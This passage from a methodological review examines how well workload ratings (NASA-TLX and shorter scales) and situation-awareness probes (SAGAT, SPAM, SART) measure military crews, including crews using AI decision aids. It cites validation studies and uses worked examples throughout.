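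They tested this version on 13 tasks with six men, who repeated each block of trials at least eight times. The new weighted score varied less between people than a single overall rating and responded more to changes in the task. The six ratings together explained between 78 and 90 percent of the variance in overall ratings, depending on the type of task. This is strong evidence that the six scales cover what people mean by workload, but weaker evidence that they measure load on the operator's capacity, because the same person gave both the six ratings and the overall rating. Six men are also a narrow sample for an instrument that soldiers, pilots and office workers now use.

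### What the weights do to the score

*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021), from Aalto University and the Finnish National Defence University, shows that paired comparisons restrict how operators can weight the six sources of workload. An operator who answers consistently ranks the sources in strict order, so the weights must be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as the gunner's are. The top source then gets one third of the total weight and the bottom source gets none, regardless of how much the operator thinks they differ. An operator who considers all six equally important cannot express that, because fifteen wins don't divide evenly among six sources, and even near-equal weights require contradictory answers.

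The cap of one third matters when a single source of workload overwhelms the operator. Suppose a commander rates time pressure at 100 and everything else at 20. Her weighted score is at most 46.7, and her raw score is 33.3. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, so her total would look unremarkable despite the extreme time pressure. Testers can avoid this by reporting the six ratings alongside the total.

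Virtanen and colleagues asked 20 qualified F/A-18 pilots to weight the six sources of workload in three ways, to see how much the weighting method matters in practice. One was the original procedure. Another was the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which pilots said how much more important one source was than another on a scale from 1 to 9. The third was the Swing method, in which they gave the most important source 100 points and each of the others 100 or fewer. Sixteen of the pilots then rated 715 simulated air combat missions.

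| Scoring method | Mean workload score |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 50.3 |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | 49.9 |
| Swing | 47.0 |
| Raw (no weights) | 43.0 |

All the differences are statistically significant, but a sample of 715 missions is large enough to make even the trivial half-point difference between the top two rows significant. The seven-point difference between the original and raw scores matters in practice. If a tester scored a crew's old display without weights and its new AI aid with them, the aid would seem to add seven points of workload even if the ratings were identical.

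The study is less clear about which weights are right. Under the original procedure, 17 of the 20 pilots gave one source of workload the maximum weight of one third. For 16 of those 17, the Analytic Hierarchy Process produced a top weight between 0.35 and 0.48, while the corresponding Swing weights were between 0.20 and 0.29. The cap evidently affects the weights, but the capped weight is too low compared with the Analytic Hierarchy Process and too high compared with Swing. The study included no outside measure, such as pilots' errors, that could show which method is more accurate.

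Testers who only want to compare conditions may not need weights. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, quote Hart's later review of 29 studies that compared raw scores with the original weighted ones. The raw score was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also had people rate the workload of filling in the questionnaire. The full version took a median of 156 seconds and the raw version 81, and median frustration was 70 for the full version and 40 for the raw one. These figures are rough because only 17 people completed those two versions. Crews also need to make the comparisons that set the weights only once for each type of task.

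### Cutting the scale for fighter pilots

Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots. The pilots averaged 548.5 flight hours, the same as in the 2021 study, so the two papers probably share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

Mansikka and Virtanen found that physical demand, with a mean rating of 13.7, added little. The average of the other five ratings ranked the missions in almost the same order as the full raw score, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The average of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the raw score and 0.76 with the weighted score. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend these three items when time is short.

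The figure of 0.83 is inflated because the three items make up half of the score they are meant to reproduce. Even if all six ratings were unrelated and equally variable, the average of any three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six. The short form also omits performance and effort, which formed a separate cluster in the analysis, so it could miss changes in either. Mansikka and Virtanen call for comparisons with physiological or performance measures.

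There is also some doubt about which three items the short form should keep. In the paper's text, mental demand and effort are the highest-rated sources of workload, but in its table, frustration is highest, at 54.7, and effort is second lowest, at 41.1. If the labels for frustration and effort were swapped in the analysis, the short form should include effort instead of frustration. A tester would want to resolve this before adopting the short form.

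Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, also suggest dropping physical demand, but they replaced frustration and performance with "emotional demand" and "performance monitoring demand", and found that the new set formed a more coherent scale. Dropping physical demand is therefore the only change the two shortened versions share. It may not suit studies of soldiers in a moving vehicle, who, unlike pilots in a fixed simulator, have to brace themselves while reading a screen.

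### Layout, rounding and the reversed item

Researchers also change the questionnaire in less deliberate ways. Babaei and colleagues sampled 75 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction and found 14 that described altered scales. Of the 75, only 14 specified the raw score and two the weighted score, so readers of the others mostly have to guess which was used.

Studies that report NASA-TLX still administer and score it differently. *Just Like This* (2026) used six sliders from 0 to 100 in steps of five. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used five items on a seven-point scale and reversed the answers about success before averaging. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) kept all six items on a seven-point scale and added a note that "perfect" was on the left. Scores from these three studies are therefore not directly comparable.

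The note in *Connecting the Dots* addresses a known problem with the reversed performance scale. An operator who has just completed several scales that run from "low" to "high" can easily mark good performance at the high end. Taylor's (2026) dissertation, *Tipping the Scales*, found that the reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers. If an operator who means 10 marks 90, the raw score rises by 13.3 points, nearly twice the gap between weighted and raw scores in the Finnish missions. When an operator gives a poor performance rating after an excellent run, the tester should ask about it before averaging the ratings.

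Taylor also found that the response format and the rounding of answers significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format could affect which experimental results were significant. *Design Matters* (2025) notes that neither the visual design nor the rounding is standardized. Rounding to the nearest five can move a rating by at most 2.5 points, but rounding it to one of seven evenly spaced values can move it by more than eight. Earlier NASA research, *Evaluation of Electronic Formats of the NASA Task Load Index*, found no significant difference between the paper form and an electronic replica, so the use of computers may not itself be the problem.

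*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) raises a deeper objection by questioning what level of measurement the ratings reach. If they only rank experiences, the difference between 30 and 40 need not equal the difference between 70 and 80, and an average has no clear meaning. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as load increases. Researchers can therefore report a drop from 80 to 60 as a decrease in workload, but not as a 25 percent reduction.

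### A harder task without higher ratings

Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 98 people typed sentences with a single key while a highlight moved across groups of letters. The highlight moved every second for half of the participants and every half second for the others. The faster version was harder by the measure they chose, since people needed an average of 11.8 steps of the highlight per character instead of 5.6. Yet its mean raw score was 48, against 52 for the slower version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

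The paper concludes that the scale may be too insensitive for such tasks, but its figures suggest a milder explanation. The harder, faster version needed about twice as many steps, but each step took half as long, so participants averaged about 5.9 seconds per character, compared with 5.6 in the easier version. They made almost the same progress in both and may have based their ratings on that progress.

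The design also made a difference hard to detect because no participant tried both speeds. Hart and Staveland had warned that people judge a task against similar experiences, and that each person may use a different reference unless the experimenter provides one. A trial in which the same crew works with and without an aid avoids much of this problem. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against comparing different crews' scores, as testers do when they set a single workload limit for everyone, than against comparing scores from the same crew.

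Some of the results favoured the scale. Participants typed once after an easy memory task and once after a difficult one, and their workload ratings for the typing hardly differed (49.9 and 50.6), so the previous task evidently did not affect their answers. However, the ratings correlated at only −0.23 with typing speed, and at 0.23 with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, in which people rate how heavily a task uses 17 mental and physical processes. Two measures of the same thing should correlate much more strongly, although several of the 17 processes, such as recognizing faces, have little to do with typing.

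### When ratings, bodies and second tasks disagree

Workload ratings depend on self-report, so researchers have long looked for measures that do not. Physiological measures include heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, brain waves and pupil size. Another method adds a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a beep sounds. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less spare capacity.

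*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reviews evidence that these methods often do not rise and fall together, as they would if they all measured one underlying workload. In one study, ratings and signals from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. Researchers usually expect higher load to make the heartbeat more regular and to strengthen fast brain waves called beta waves, but some studies found the opposite.

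Matthews and colleagues summarize four sets of simulations, including nuclear plant control and the operation of uncrewed vehicles. Every change designed to increase workload raised the ratings and at least one physiological signal, but which signals responded differed substantially between settings. A heart measure that works for nuclear operators may therefore fail to detect workload changes in drone operators. However, Matthews and colleagues also cite a study of nuclear plant operators in which ratings, physiological signals and secondary-task performance agreed.

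Workload ratings also diverge from performance on the main task. Matthews and colleagues list ten performance measures from experiments with 101 to 342 people. Overall workload had the expected relationship with only four of them, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. The individual items explain part of this. In a 12-minute test of sustained attention with 342 people, the overall score had practically no correlation with accuracy (−0.01). But people who rated their own performance as poor tended to be less accurate (−0.42), and people who reported more effort tended to be more accurate (0.23). Both answers increase the workload score, so their opposite relationships with accuracy largely cancelled out in the total.

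A workload rating can be valid even if it is only weakly related to performance. If a gunner maintains his accuracy by working harder, his rating should rise while his hit rate stays the same. This early warning that performance may decline is a good reason to measure workload. Disagreement between ratings, physiological signals and secondary tasks is a more serious concern, because all three are supposed to register the extra effort.

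### One workload, several, or none

The disagreement has at least three possible explanations, and they lead to different advice. One is that workload is a single thing and the instruments measure it poorly. There is plenty of evidence that the instruments are poor. Operators rate a whole run from memory and may give too much weight to its worst moments. Movement disturbs electrodes, changes in light affect the pupils, and the heart responds to fear and exertion as well as to thought. A button press may be slow because the operator's hands are busy. If this explanation is right, better equipment and a resting baseline for each operator should make the measures agree more closely. Matthews and colleagues expect some improvement but doubt that the measures would ever become interchangeable.

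Another explanation is that there are several kinds of workload. Multiple resource theory holds that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, and for words and spatial positions. A gunner searching a screen may answer a beep promptly and still miss a second vehicle, because the beep draws on hearing and the search on sight. The secondary task works, but it measures the wrong capacity. A tester who accepts this account should choose a secondary task that competes with the job for the same capacity, such as spotting a warning light.

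Matthews and colleagues add that ratings may mainly reflect how people judge their own situation. In three experiments, higher scores correlated positively with feeling threatened by the task (0.30 to 0.45) and negatively with a sense of control (−0.29 to −0.37). In two of the three, the overall score was unrelated to performance. Ratings can therefore be a consistent measure of the operator's experience without indicating how well the operator is doing.

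The most sceptical explanation is that no single thing called workload exists. De Winter argues that a NASA-TLX score reflects only what people marked on the form and how the researcher processed it, but that the score is still worth using if it predicts something important. Insurers, similarly, can use a questionnaire that forecasts accidents without agreeing on what trait it measures.

This defence has some support, since Matthews and colleagues point to aircraft whose design improved because of workload assessment. But it relies on prediction instead of theory, and most of the evidence above does not meet that demanding standard. Operators usually fill in NASA-TLX after a run, when they often know how it went, and one of the six items is a rating of their own performance. Failure can also make a task feel more burdensome. A correlation between the score and performance in the same run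 therefore does not show that the score can predict performance. A better test would use ratings from one exercise to predict which crews miss radio calls or accept false boxes in the next. Without a supporting theory, success with fighter pilots would not justify using the same threshold for a vehicle crew.

### Shorter scales for crews at work

Several shorter scales suit military testers, who often have less than a minute of a crew's time. On the Bedford scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, the operator answers a few yes-or-no questions to reach a rating from 1 to 10, based mainly on how much capacity was left for other tasks. The US Air Force's Crew Status Survey has one seven-point scale for fatigue and another for workload. For instantaneous self-assessment, which originated in air traffic control, operators press one of five buttons at regular intervals while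 they work.

| Scale | When it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | After a run, to find out where the load came from | Relies on memory and takes longest |
| Bedford | After a distinct phase, such as an approach or an attack, to judge spare capacity | Does not identify the source of the load |
| Crew Status Survey | During long missions, when tiredness may explain a high rating | Gives only a coarse picture of workload |
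| Instantaneous self-assessment | During a run, to locate peaks | Interrupts the operator, most of all when he is busy |

Whether operators rate their workload during a run or afterwards matters most when the work is uneven. If a gunner rates his workload every two minutes for an hour, pressing 2 each time except during a four-minute rush, when he presses 5 twice, his average is 2.2. That is close to what a quiet watch would produce, but the sequence shows when he was overloaded. Nobody knows how far a single rating at the end would reflect the average, the peak or the total amount of work. Testers can also learn from unanswered prompts, since an overloaded operator may not have time to press a button.

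### What a low score can mean

If workload ratings fall when operators use an AI aid, the aid may have relieved them, or they may have stopped doing part of the job. Hart and Staveland noted that people can reduce their workload by dropping tasks, lowering their standards or refusing to try harder. Very low demand can also harm performance, because attention drifts. Even people with nothing to do may not score zero. Babaei and colleagues cite two groups who only had to wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8.

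Suppose two gunners' raw workload scores both fall from 57 to 35 when they receive the aid. One uses it to find vehicles sooner and spends the time saved checking doubtful boxes, while the other accepts every box. Both report less effort and time pressure. Both may rate their own performance as good, because the second gunner cannot know which of the boxes he accepted were false.

A secondary task may not distinguish the two gunners either, because both have capacity to spare and may answer the radio quickly. The tester has to examine how they check the aid, for example by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many each gunner rejects, or by recording how long he looks at a box before accepting it. If a gunner reports a lower workload but catches as many errors as before, the aid has probably relieved him. If he catches fewer, the lower rating probably reflects work he is no longer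 doing.

A higher workload rating can be a good sign for the same reason. A gunner who starts to question the aid's recommendations will probably report more mental demand and effort than one who accepts them all. Matthews and colleagues also describe engaging, game-like tasks in which workload ratings and performance rose together because people tried harder when the tasks demanded more.

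## Validation studies of situation-awareness probes

Testers can check an operator's answers to situation-awareness probes against the actual situation, but they cannot check workload ratings this way. Researchers still disagree about whether the probes disrupt the operator and how closely the scores relate to combat performance.

### How SAGAT works

*Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) introduced the best-known probe technique. To work out what an operator needs to know, testers first interview experienced people about the job's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. For example, an air-defence crew might aim to protect an airfield without shooting down friendly aircraft. To decide whether to engage a track (the radar's running record of one flying object), the crew needs to know where the object is, whether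 it is behaving like a friendly aircraft and whether it will reach the airfield.

This preparation can take a lot of work. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) drew up such a list for fighter pilots in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. They reviewed about 200 articles, reports and manuals, extracted 298 items, had instructors shorten the list, and asked 61 F/A-18 pilots to rate the importance of the remaining items. The final list has about 30 attributes, such as the position of an enemy aircraft and whether anyone has targeted it.

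Testers then write questions at the three levels of awareness. An air-defence crew might face these:

| Level | Sample questions | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many unidentified tracks are within 50 km of the airfield? What is the altitude of track 12? | The simulation's record at the moment of the freeze |
| Comprehension | Which track is the greatest threat to the airfield? Is track 12 keeping to the corridor for friendly aircraft? | The record, combined with the rules or an expert's judgement |
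| Projection | Which track will come within range of the launchers first? Where will track 12 be in two minutes if it holds its course? | A calculation from positions, speeds and courses |

The tester freezes the simulation when the operators don't expect it, blanks the displays and has each operator answer questions alone. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, collects the published advice on timing. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the run, later ones should follow at intervals of three to six minutes, and none should last more than two minutes. Each run needs at least two or three freezes, with 10 to 15 questions at each. An operator who answers 12 questions at each of three freezes gives 36 answers, or about a dozen for each level of situation awareness.

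The tester then scores each question or level separately. Projection questions need careful wording because the crew's actions can change what happens. For example, if asked where track 12 will be in two minutes, an operator who is about to shoot it down could reasonably answer that it will be gone.

### SPAM and SART

SPAM leaves the displays on and the task running. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues tested it on 12 experienced air traffic controllers in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (1999). An experimenter phoned the controller, read out a question, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and timed the reply. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about four more to answer. The time to pick up roughly indicates how busy the controller is, and the time to answer shows how readily the controller can find or work out the information.

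In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demand on their attention, how much attention they had to spare and how well they understood the situation, instead of answering questions that have right answers. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), guidance for military testers, notes that such questionnaires suit almost any system and need little preparation, but cautions against relying on them where awareness is critical to the system under test.

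### Sensitivity and prediction across studies

Endsley (2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, which covers 243 studies. She counted a measure as sensitive if it detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT was sensitive in 94 percent of studies, SPAM in 64 percent, and other questions asked during the task in 73 percent. She found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

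Endsley devised SAGAT, so her counting rules deserve a close look. The 94 percent covers only the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure and had enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5 percent, so the other 88 must have averaged roughly 80 percent. Leaving out poorly run studies is reasonable for learning what SAGAT can do at its best. A tester who can fit in only one freeze, or who plans to combine all the answers into one score, should expect a figure closer to 80 percent.

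The evidence on predicting performance has a more serious problem. Endsley gave a paper full marks if any awareness score significantly predicted any measure of performance, regardless of how many other correlations were not significant. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, calculated how easy this test is to pass. With 24 participants, the median in these papers, and a true correlation of 0.29, a single correlation has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. A paper that reports three has a 79 percent chance that at least one will. Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, a paper with ten independent correlations would pass about 40 percent of the time.

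Endsley's average correlations also included only results that were significant or nearly so. In a study of 24 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to qualify, which rules out a low average. Bakdash and colleagues extracted all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers. The mean was 0.46 for those that were significant or nearly so, and 0.29 for the full set. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers leave out the values of another 139 correlations that were evidently tested.

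Bakdash and his co-authors (2021) systematically reviewed 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness. The mean correlation with performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 265 effects from 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

A correlation of 0.26 is useful for research but a weak basis for judging a crew. If awareness and performance scores are normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen crews, the one with the higher awareness score will also perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bakdash concludes that awareness may not capture the mental processes behind good performance, that major theories may need revision, and that a display that improves awareness may not improve performance.

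Weak correlations between awareness scores and performance have other possible explanations. Awareness only makes a good decision more likely, and a crew that detects an incoming missile may have no interceptors left. Unreliable measurement also weakens correlations. One study of nursing students found internal consistency between 0.37 and 0.72 for SAGAT, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the reliability of the awareness score were 0.5 and that of the performance score 0.7, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.26. The theory could therefore still hold, but testers would have only the unreliable score to work with.

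*Measuring Situation Awareness* nevertheless recommends SAGAT as current best practice, which is best read as ranking it first among imperfect tools. The review identified 38 tools, covering self-ratings, observers' ratings, questions and physiological measures, and most had little evidence of validity. SAGAT had more than any other, though the supporting evidence the review cites comes from Endsley's own two syntheses. Many different researchers conducted the underlying studies, which reduces the concern about independence. Researchers have also often validated other tools by checking them against SAGAT, which favours tools that resemble it.

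### Whether asking disturbs the operator

Published studies have reported disruption from SPAM more often than from SAGAT, even though SAGAT freezes the simulation. Endsley found no harm to performance or workload from SAGAT in any of the 11 studies that checked for it, while SPAM caused problems in 6 of 15. One explanation is that a freeze suspends the job, whereas a SPAM question comes while the operator is still working. However, finding no harm in 11 studies is compatible with a true rate of harm of almost one in four. Bakdash and colleagues also object to treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

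Sarter and Woods, early critics, objected that the questions can also prompt the operator, and performance data cannot rule this out. An operator who had forgotten the airfield may perform better after a question about it, and later answers would then be affected by the prompting. Drawing each set of questions at random from a large pool should reduce the effect, and including some runs without freezes for comparison would show part of how large it is. *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats the issue as unresolved.

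### Memory and knowing where to look

Critics have argued that SAGAT tests recall because it blanks the displays. Endsley replies that scores do not depend on people's working memory. That answers the criticism, but Durso and colleagues also argued that controllers don't need to memorize an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it. Controllers sometimes do surprisingly poorly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them, but this probably doesn't mean they have lost track of the traffic.

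SPAM was meant to credit operators for knowing where to find information, but it has its own weaknesses. Operators can wait for a quiet moment to take the call, so the tester samples their awareness when they are least busy. They can also trade accuracy for speed, and their response times tend to vary with workload. Recording how long they take to pick up helps the tester detect a postponed question, but not determine what the operator knew while the telephone was ringing.

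The objection matters most for perception. An operator can safely forget the altitude of track 12 if it is always on the screen and there is time to look, but there may not be time when the crew has ten seconds to respond to a missile. A conventional radar display does not show which track is the greatest threat or which will arrive first, so an operator who cannot answer those questions with the screen blank has probably not worked out the answers. Testers could therefore reserve SAGAT for comprehension, projection and whatever the crew must know without looking, and use SPAM for facts the crew can look up.

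### Self-ratings and confidence

The basic argument against SART, which the evidence mostly supports, is that people don't know what they have missed. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT or SPAM scores. SART did correlate with NASA-TLX, as expected, since two of SART's three parts concern attention. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success, even if they understood little of what was going on.

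QUASA measures knowledge and confidence separately by asking people factual questions and how sure they are of each answer. In one study, operators who rated their situation awareness higher on SART tended to be more confident in their answers but less accurate. A single study cannot establish a general pattern, but this result casts doubt on using SART as a measure of knowledge.

Confidence is still worth recording alongside the answers. Two air-defence operators who both answer wrongly when asked whether track 12 is hostile would get the same SAGAT score, but the one who is unsure will probably check, while the one who is certain has no reason to.

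### Why the levels need separate scores

Durso and colleagues found that controllers' knowledge of the present and of the future could relate to performance in opposite ways. At the end of each scenario, an expert counted the control actions still needed to move the traffic safely out of the sector, with fewer actions indicating more efficient control. Controllers who correctly answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, but those who correctly answered more about the present had more. The four who did well only on questions about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and the two who did well only on questions about the future averaged 8.

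Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers focused on the present at the expense of what was coming. The study had 12 participants and a lenient threshold for including predictors, so the exact figures mean little. The warning against using a single total still holds, because that total would have combined two scores that pointed in opposite directions.

The same study included scenarios with planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly. Controllers working alone caught half of the errors, and none of their SAGAT, SPAM or SART results from other scenarios predicted how many they caught. When a colleague assisted them, SAGAT questions about the present accounted for 20 percent of the variation in the number caught. Testers who want to know whether a crew will notice an AI aid's mistakes would do better to plant some than to rely on an awareness score.

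### Shared and complementary knowledge

In an air-defence crew, one member may follow the radar tracks while another counts the missiles ready to fire, and both need to know which tracks the crew has already engaged. Researchers define team awareness as the degree to which each member knows what their own job requires, and shared awareness as the degree to which members have the same knowledge of what they both need. Members' agreement across all probe questions is a poor measure of either, because a crew that divides its work well will score low.

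Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, set out five possible results when two people answer the same question. Suppose a radar operator and a commander answer ten questions that matter to both:

| Radar operator | Commander | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 1 |
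| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 1 |

Suppose two team members answer the same situation-awareness questions with an average accuracy of 65 percent. At least one of them knows the answer to 80 percent of the questions, they agree on 60 percent, and they agree on the right answer to 50 percent. A single percentage for "team awareness" could refer to any of these four figures. They also agree on a wrong answer to 10 percent of the questions, which is arguably the most dangerous result because neither has a reason to question the other. Some earlier researchers counted such agreement as shared but inaccurate awareness, while Saner and colleagues count only shared knowledge that is also correct.

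Saner and colleagues studied 17 people training to coordinate the rescue of missing personnel. The trainees worked in four separate rooms, and the exercise stopped 15 times for questions about how many incidents were under way and what was happening in each. Some trainees reported incidents that did not exist, so the researchers reduced each person's score in proportion to the error in their incident count. Someone who reported four incidents when there were three had their score on the remaining questions multiplied by 0.67, which lowered a score of 90 percent to 60 percent.

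To score agreement, they compared two people's shares of correct answers to each question, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

similarity = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Shares of 0.9 and 0.6 give a similarity of 0.8. The formula gives zero if either person got everything wrong, but otherwise it depends more on how close the two scores are than on what both people know. Two people who each answer 20 percent of the questions correctly have a similarity of 1, the maximum. So do two people who each describe two of four incidents correctly, even if they get none of the same incidents right. Counting the questions that both answered correctly would avoid this problem.

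Saner and colleagues expected shared awareness to be highest among people close to the central team that coordinated the rescues, but it was higher among people further away. Position in the organization may have this effect, but the formula could also have contributed, since two people with equally patchy knowledge can appear well matched. Salmon reviewed the existing techniques for command-and-control systems in *Situation awareness measurement* and concluded that there was not yet a valid and reliable one designed for that setting.

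### Awareness and losses in simulated air combat

Mansikka and colleagues wanted to measure a team's awareness without interrupting the mission. They had 39 pilots fly simulated missions in 15 flights of four aircraft, and restricted the data link that passes information between aircraft and from the ground controller to make awareness harder to maintain. After each mission, an instructor replayed it, paused at critical moments and asked the pilots what they had known. For each attribute and level, a pilot got one point only if his knowledge would have supported a well-informed decision, so the flight's score ran from 0 to 4.

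| Data link | Mean awareness score | Mean friendly losses | Mean kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.54 | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| Between aircraft only | 2.58 | 0.70 | 5.53 |
| Off | 1.72 | 0.97 | 5.57 |

Flights with higher situation-awareness scores lost fewer aircraft, but the benefit shrank as scores rose. With the full data link, the fitted curve implies that raising the score from 3.2 to 3.5 saves about 1.5 aircraft, while raising it from 3.5 to 3.8 saves about 0.1. The curve accounted for 86 percent of the variation in losses. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because they fitted straight lines to a curved relationship.

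This may partly explain the bend, but a simpler cause is that a flight cannot lose fewer than zero aircraft. With an average loss of 0.40, many flights must have lost none, so more awareness could not have improved their result. When the link worked only between aircraft, the curve accounted for 67 percent of the variation, and a straight line based on perception alone accounted for about as much. The relationship with kills was weaker and appeared only with the full data link.

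The method may also explain why the relationship was so much stronger than the 0.26 in the pooled studies. The instructor had seen who was shot down before judging what each pilot had known, and the pilots could replay the mission before answering. Knowing the outcome could easily have influenced both the instructor's judgments and the pilots' answers. An interviewer who did not know the result would provide a stricter test. With the data link off, every flight scored zero on projection, yet flights still lost fewer than one of their four aircraft on average. Either these pilots could fight well without anticipating events, or the scoring failed to detect their anticipation.

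### When the AI holds part of the picture

If the air-defence crew gets an AI aid that labels each track as friendly or hostile and ranks the threats, an operator can answer the question about the greatest threat by remembering the top line of the list on the screen. That question tested comprehension before the crew had the aid, but now the score may rise even though the operator understands less. Researchers have often found that awareness falls as automation takes over more of the work.

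Perception scores can also fall without any loss to the defence of the airfield. If the aid keeps track of 40 positions so that the crew doesn't have to, operators will remember fewer of them. Testers therefore need to repeat the goal analysis for the new job before they compare the crew with and without the aid. Some researchers treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Testers can't put SAGAT questions to software, but they can log what it displayed at each freeze and compare that with the true situation.

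With this log, testers can separately score the questions on which the aid is wrong. Suppose the aid's picture gives the right answer to 18 of 20 questions. An operator who repeats it scores 90 percent. A second operator gets 17 right, including the two on which the aid is wrong, and scores 85 percent. The second operator is the better safeguard against the aid's errors, but only the separate score shows this. The aid can also distort team scores. If the radar operator and the commander both believe its false label for track 12, their agreement score rises even though both are wrong.

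Testers can also ask about the aid itself:

| Level | Sample questions about the aid |
|---|---|
| Perception | Which radars is the aid receiving data from? Is it set to recommend engagements or to start them by itself? |
| Comprehension | Which of its current labels depend on a single sensor? Which kinds of aircraft does it often confuse? |
| Projection | What will it do if track 12 turns back? Will its labels remain dependable if jamming gets worse? |

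Questions about the radars and the aid could expose a problem before it leads operators to give wrong answers about what is in the sky. If one radar failed a minute ago, the displayed positions may still be nearly right, so a crew that hasn't noticed the failure will do well on questions about what is in the sky but badly on the question about which radars are working. Similarly, an operator who knows that the aid confuses small drones with birds has a reason to check those labels and not others, which is the selective reliance testers hope to see.

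The correct answers to questions about an AI aid are harder to establish than the answers to questions about tracks. The aid's log shows its mode and which sensors are working, but testers have to run the aid under heavier jamming to find out what it would do there. SAGAT's record of sensitivity also may not carry over to these questions, because a question about an aid's limits may test what the operator learned in training more than what he or she noticed during the run.

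Designers can make information about the aid easier to see, for instance by displaying its reasons or its uncertainty. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed research on this kind of transparency in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The extra information also competes for the attention that operators need for the tracks, so testers should score questions about the aid separately from questions about the tracks. A question about which radars are working will prompt most operators to check them as soon as the simulation resumes, so a tester who wants to know whether crews notice a failure on their own has to save that question for the last freeze.

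## Laboratory experiments that took several measures at once

A validation study usually examines one measure at a time. Experiments that record several measures on the same people can show whether the measures change together when people get an aid. If an aid shortens decisions, lowers workload ratings and reduces errors, a tester could use any one of these measures alone. If only some of them change, the conclusion about the aid depends on which ones the tester recorded.

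### Early experiments with simulated aids

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had 18 people make targeting decisions by hand and with four kinds of aid. One aid only organized the information, while the other three supported the decision itself. People decided faster than by hand when the aid was right, but made worse decisions when it was wrong. If the aid was generally reliable, its errors did more harm when it supported the decision than when it only organized information, but if it was less reliable, its errors did harm in both cases. An average over all trials would mix the gain in speed with the loss of accuracy, in proportions set by the error rate the experimenters chose.

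Later experiments varied an agent's transparency, meaning how much it discloses about its recommendations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with an agent that proposed a preferred plan and a backup for every mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Trust ratings and performance rose with transparency. Workload, measured both subjectively and objectively, did not increase, and neither did response time, although earlier research had found that transparency required more time and effort from operators.

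The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions at every level, so trust rose without any improvement in the agent. The operators did not accept more bad plans as their trust rose, and their performance improved. They could catch the agent's errors because these came from outside information, such as the commander's intent, which an operator who knew it could compare with the plan. An operator may have nothing similar to check against when an agent misclassifies a vehicle in a blurred image.

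Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, found that the transparency of a squad's robot affected situation awareness and trust, again with no detectable difference in workload. The aids in these early experiments were simulated or rule-based, so the experimenters could decide in advance when the aids would fail.

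### Soldiers in simulated combat vehicles

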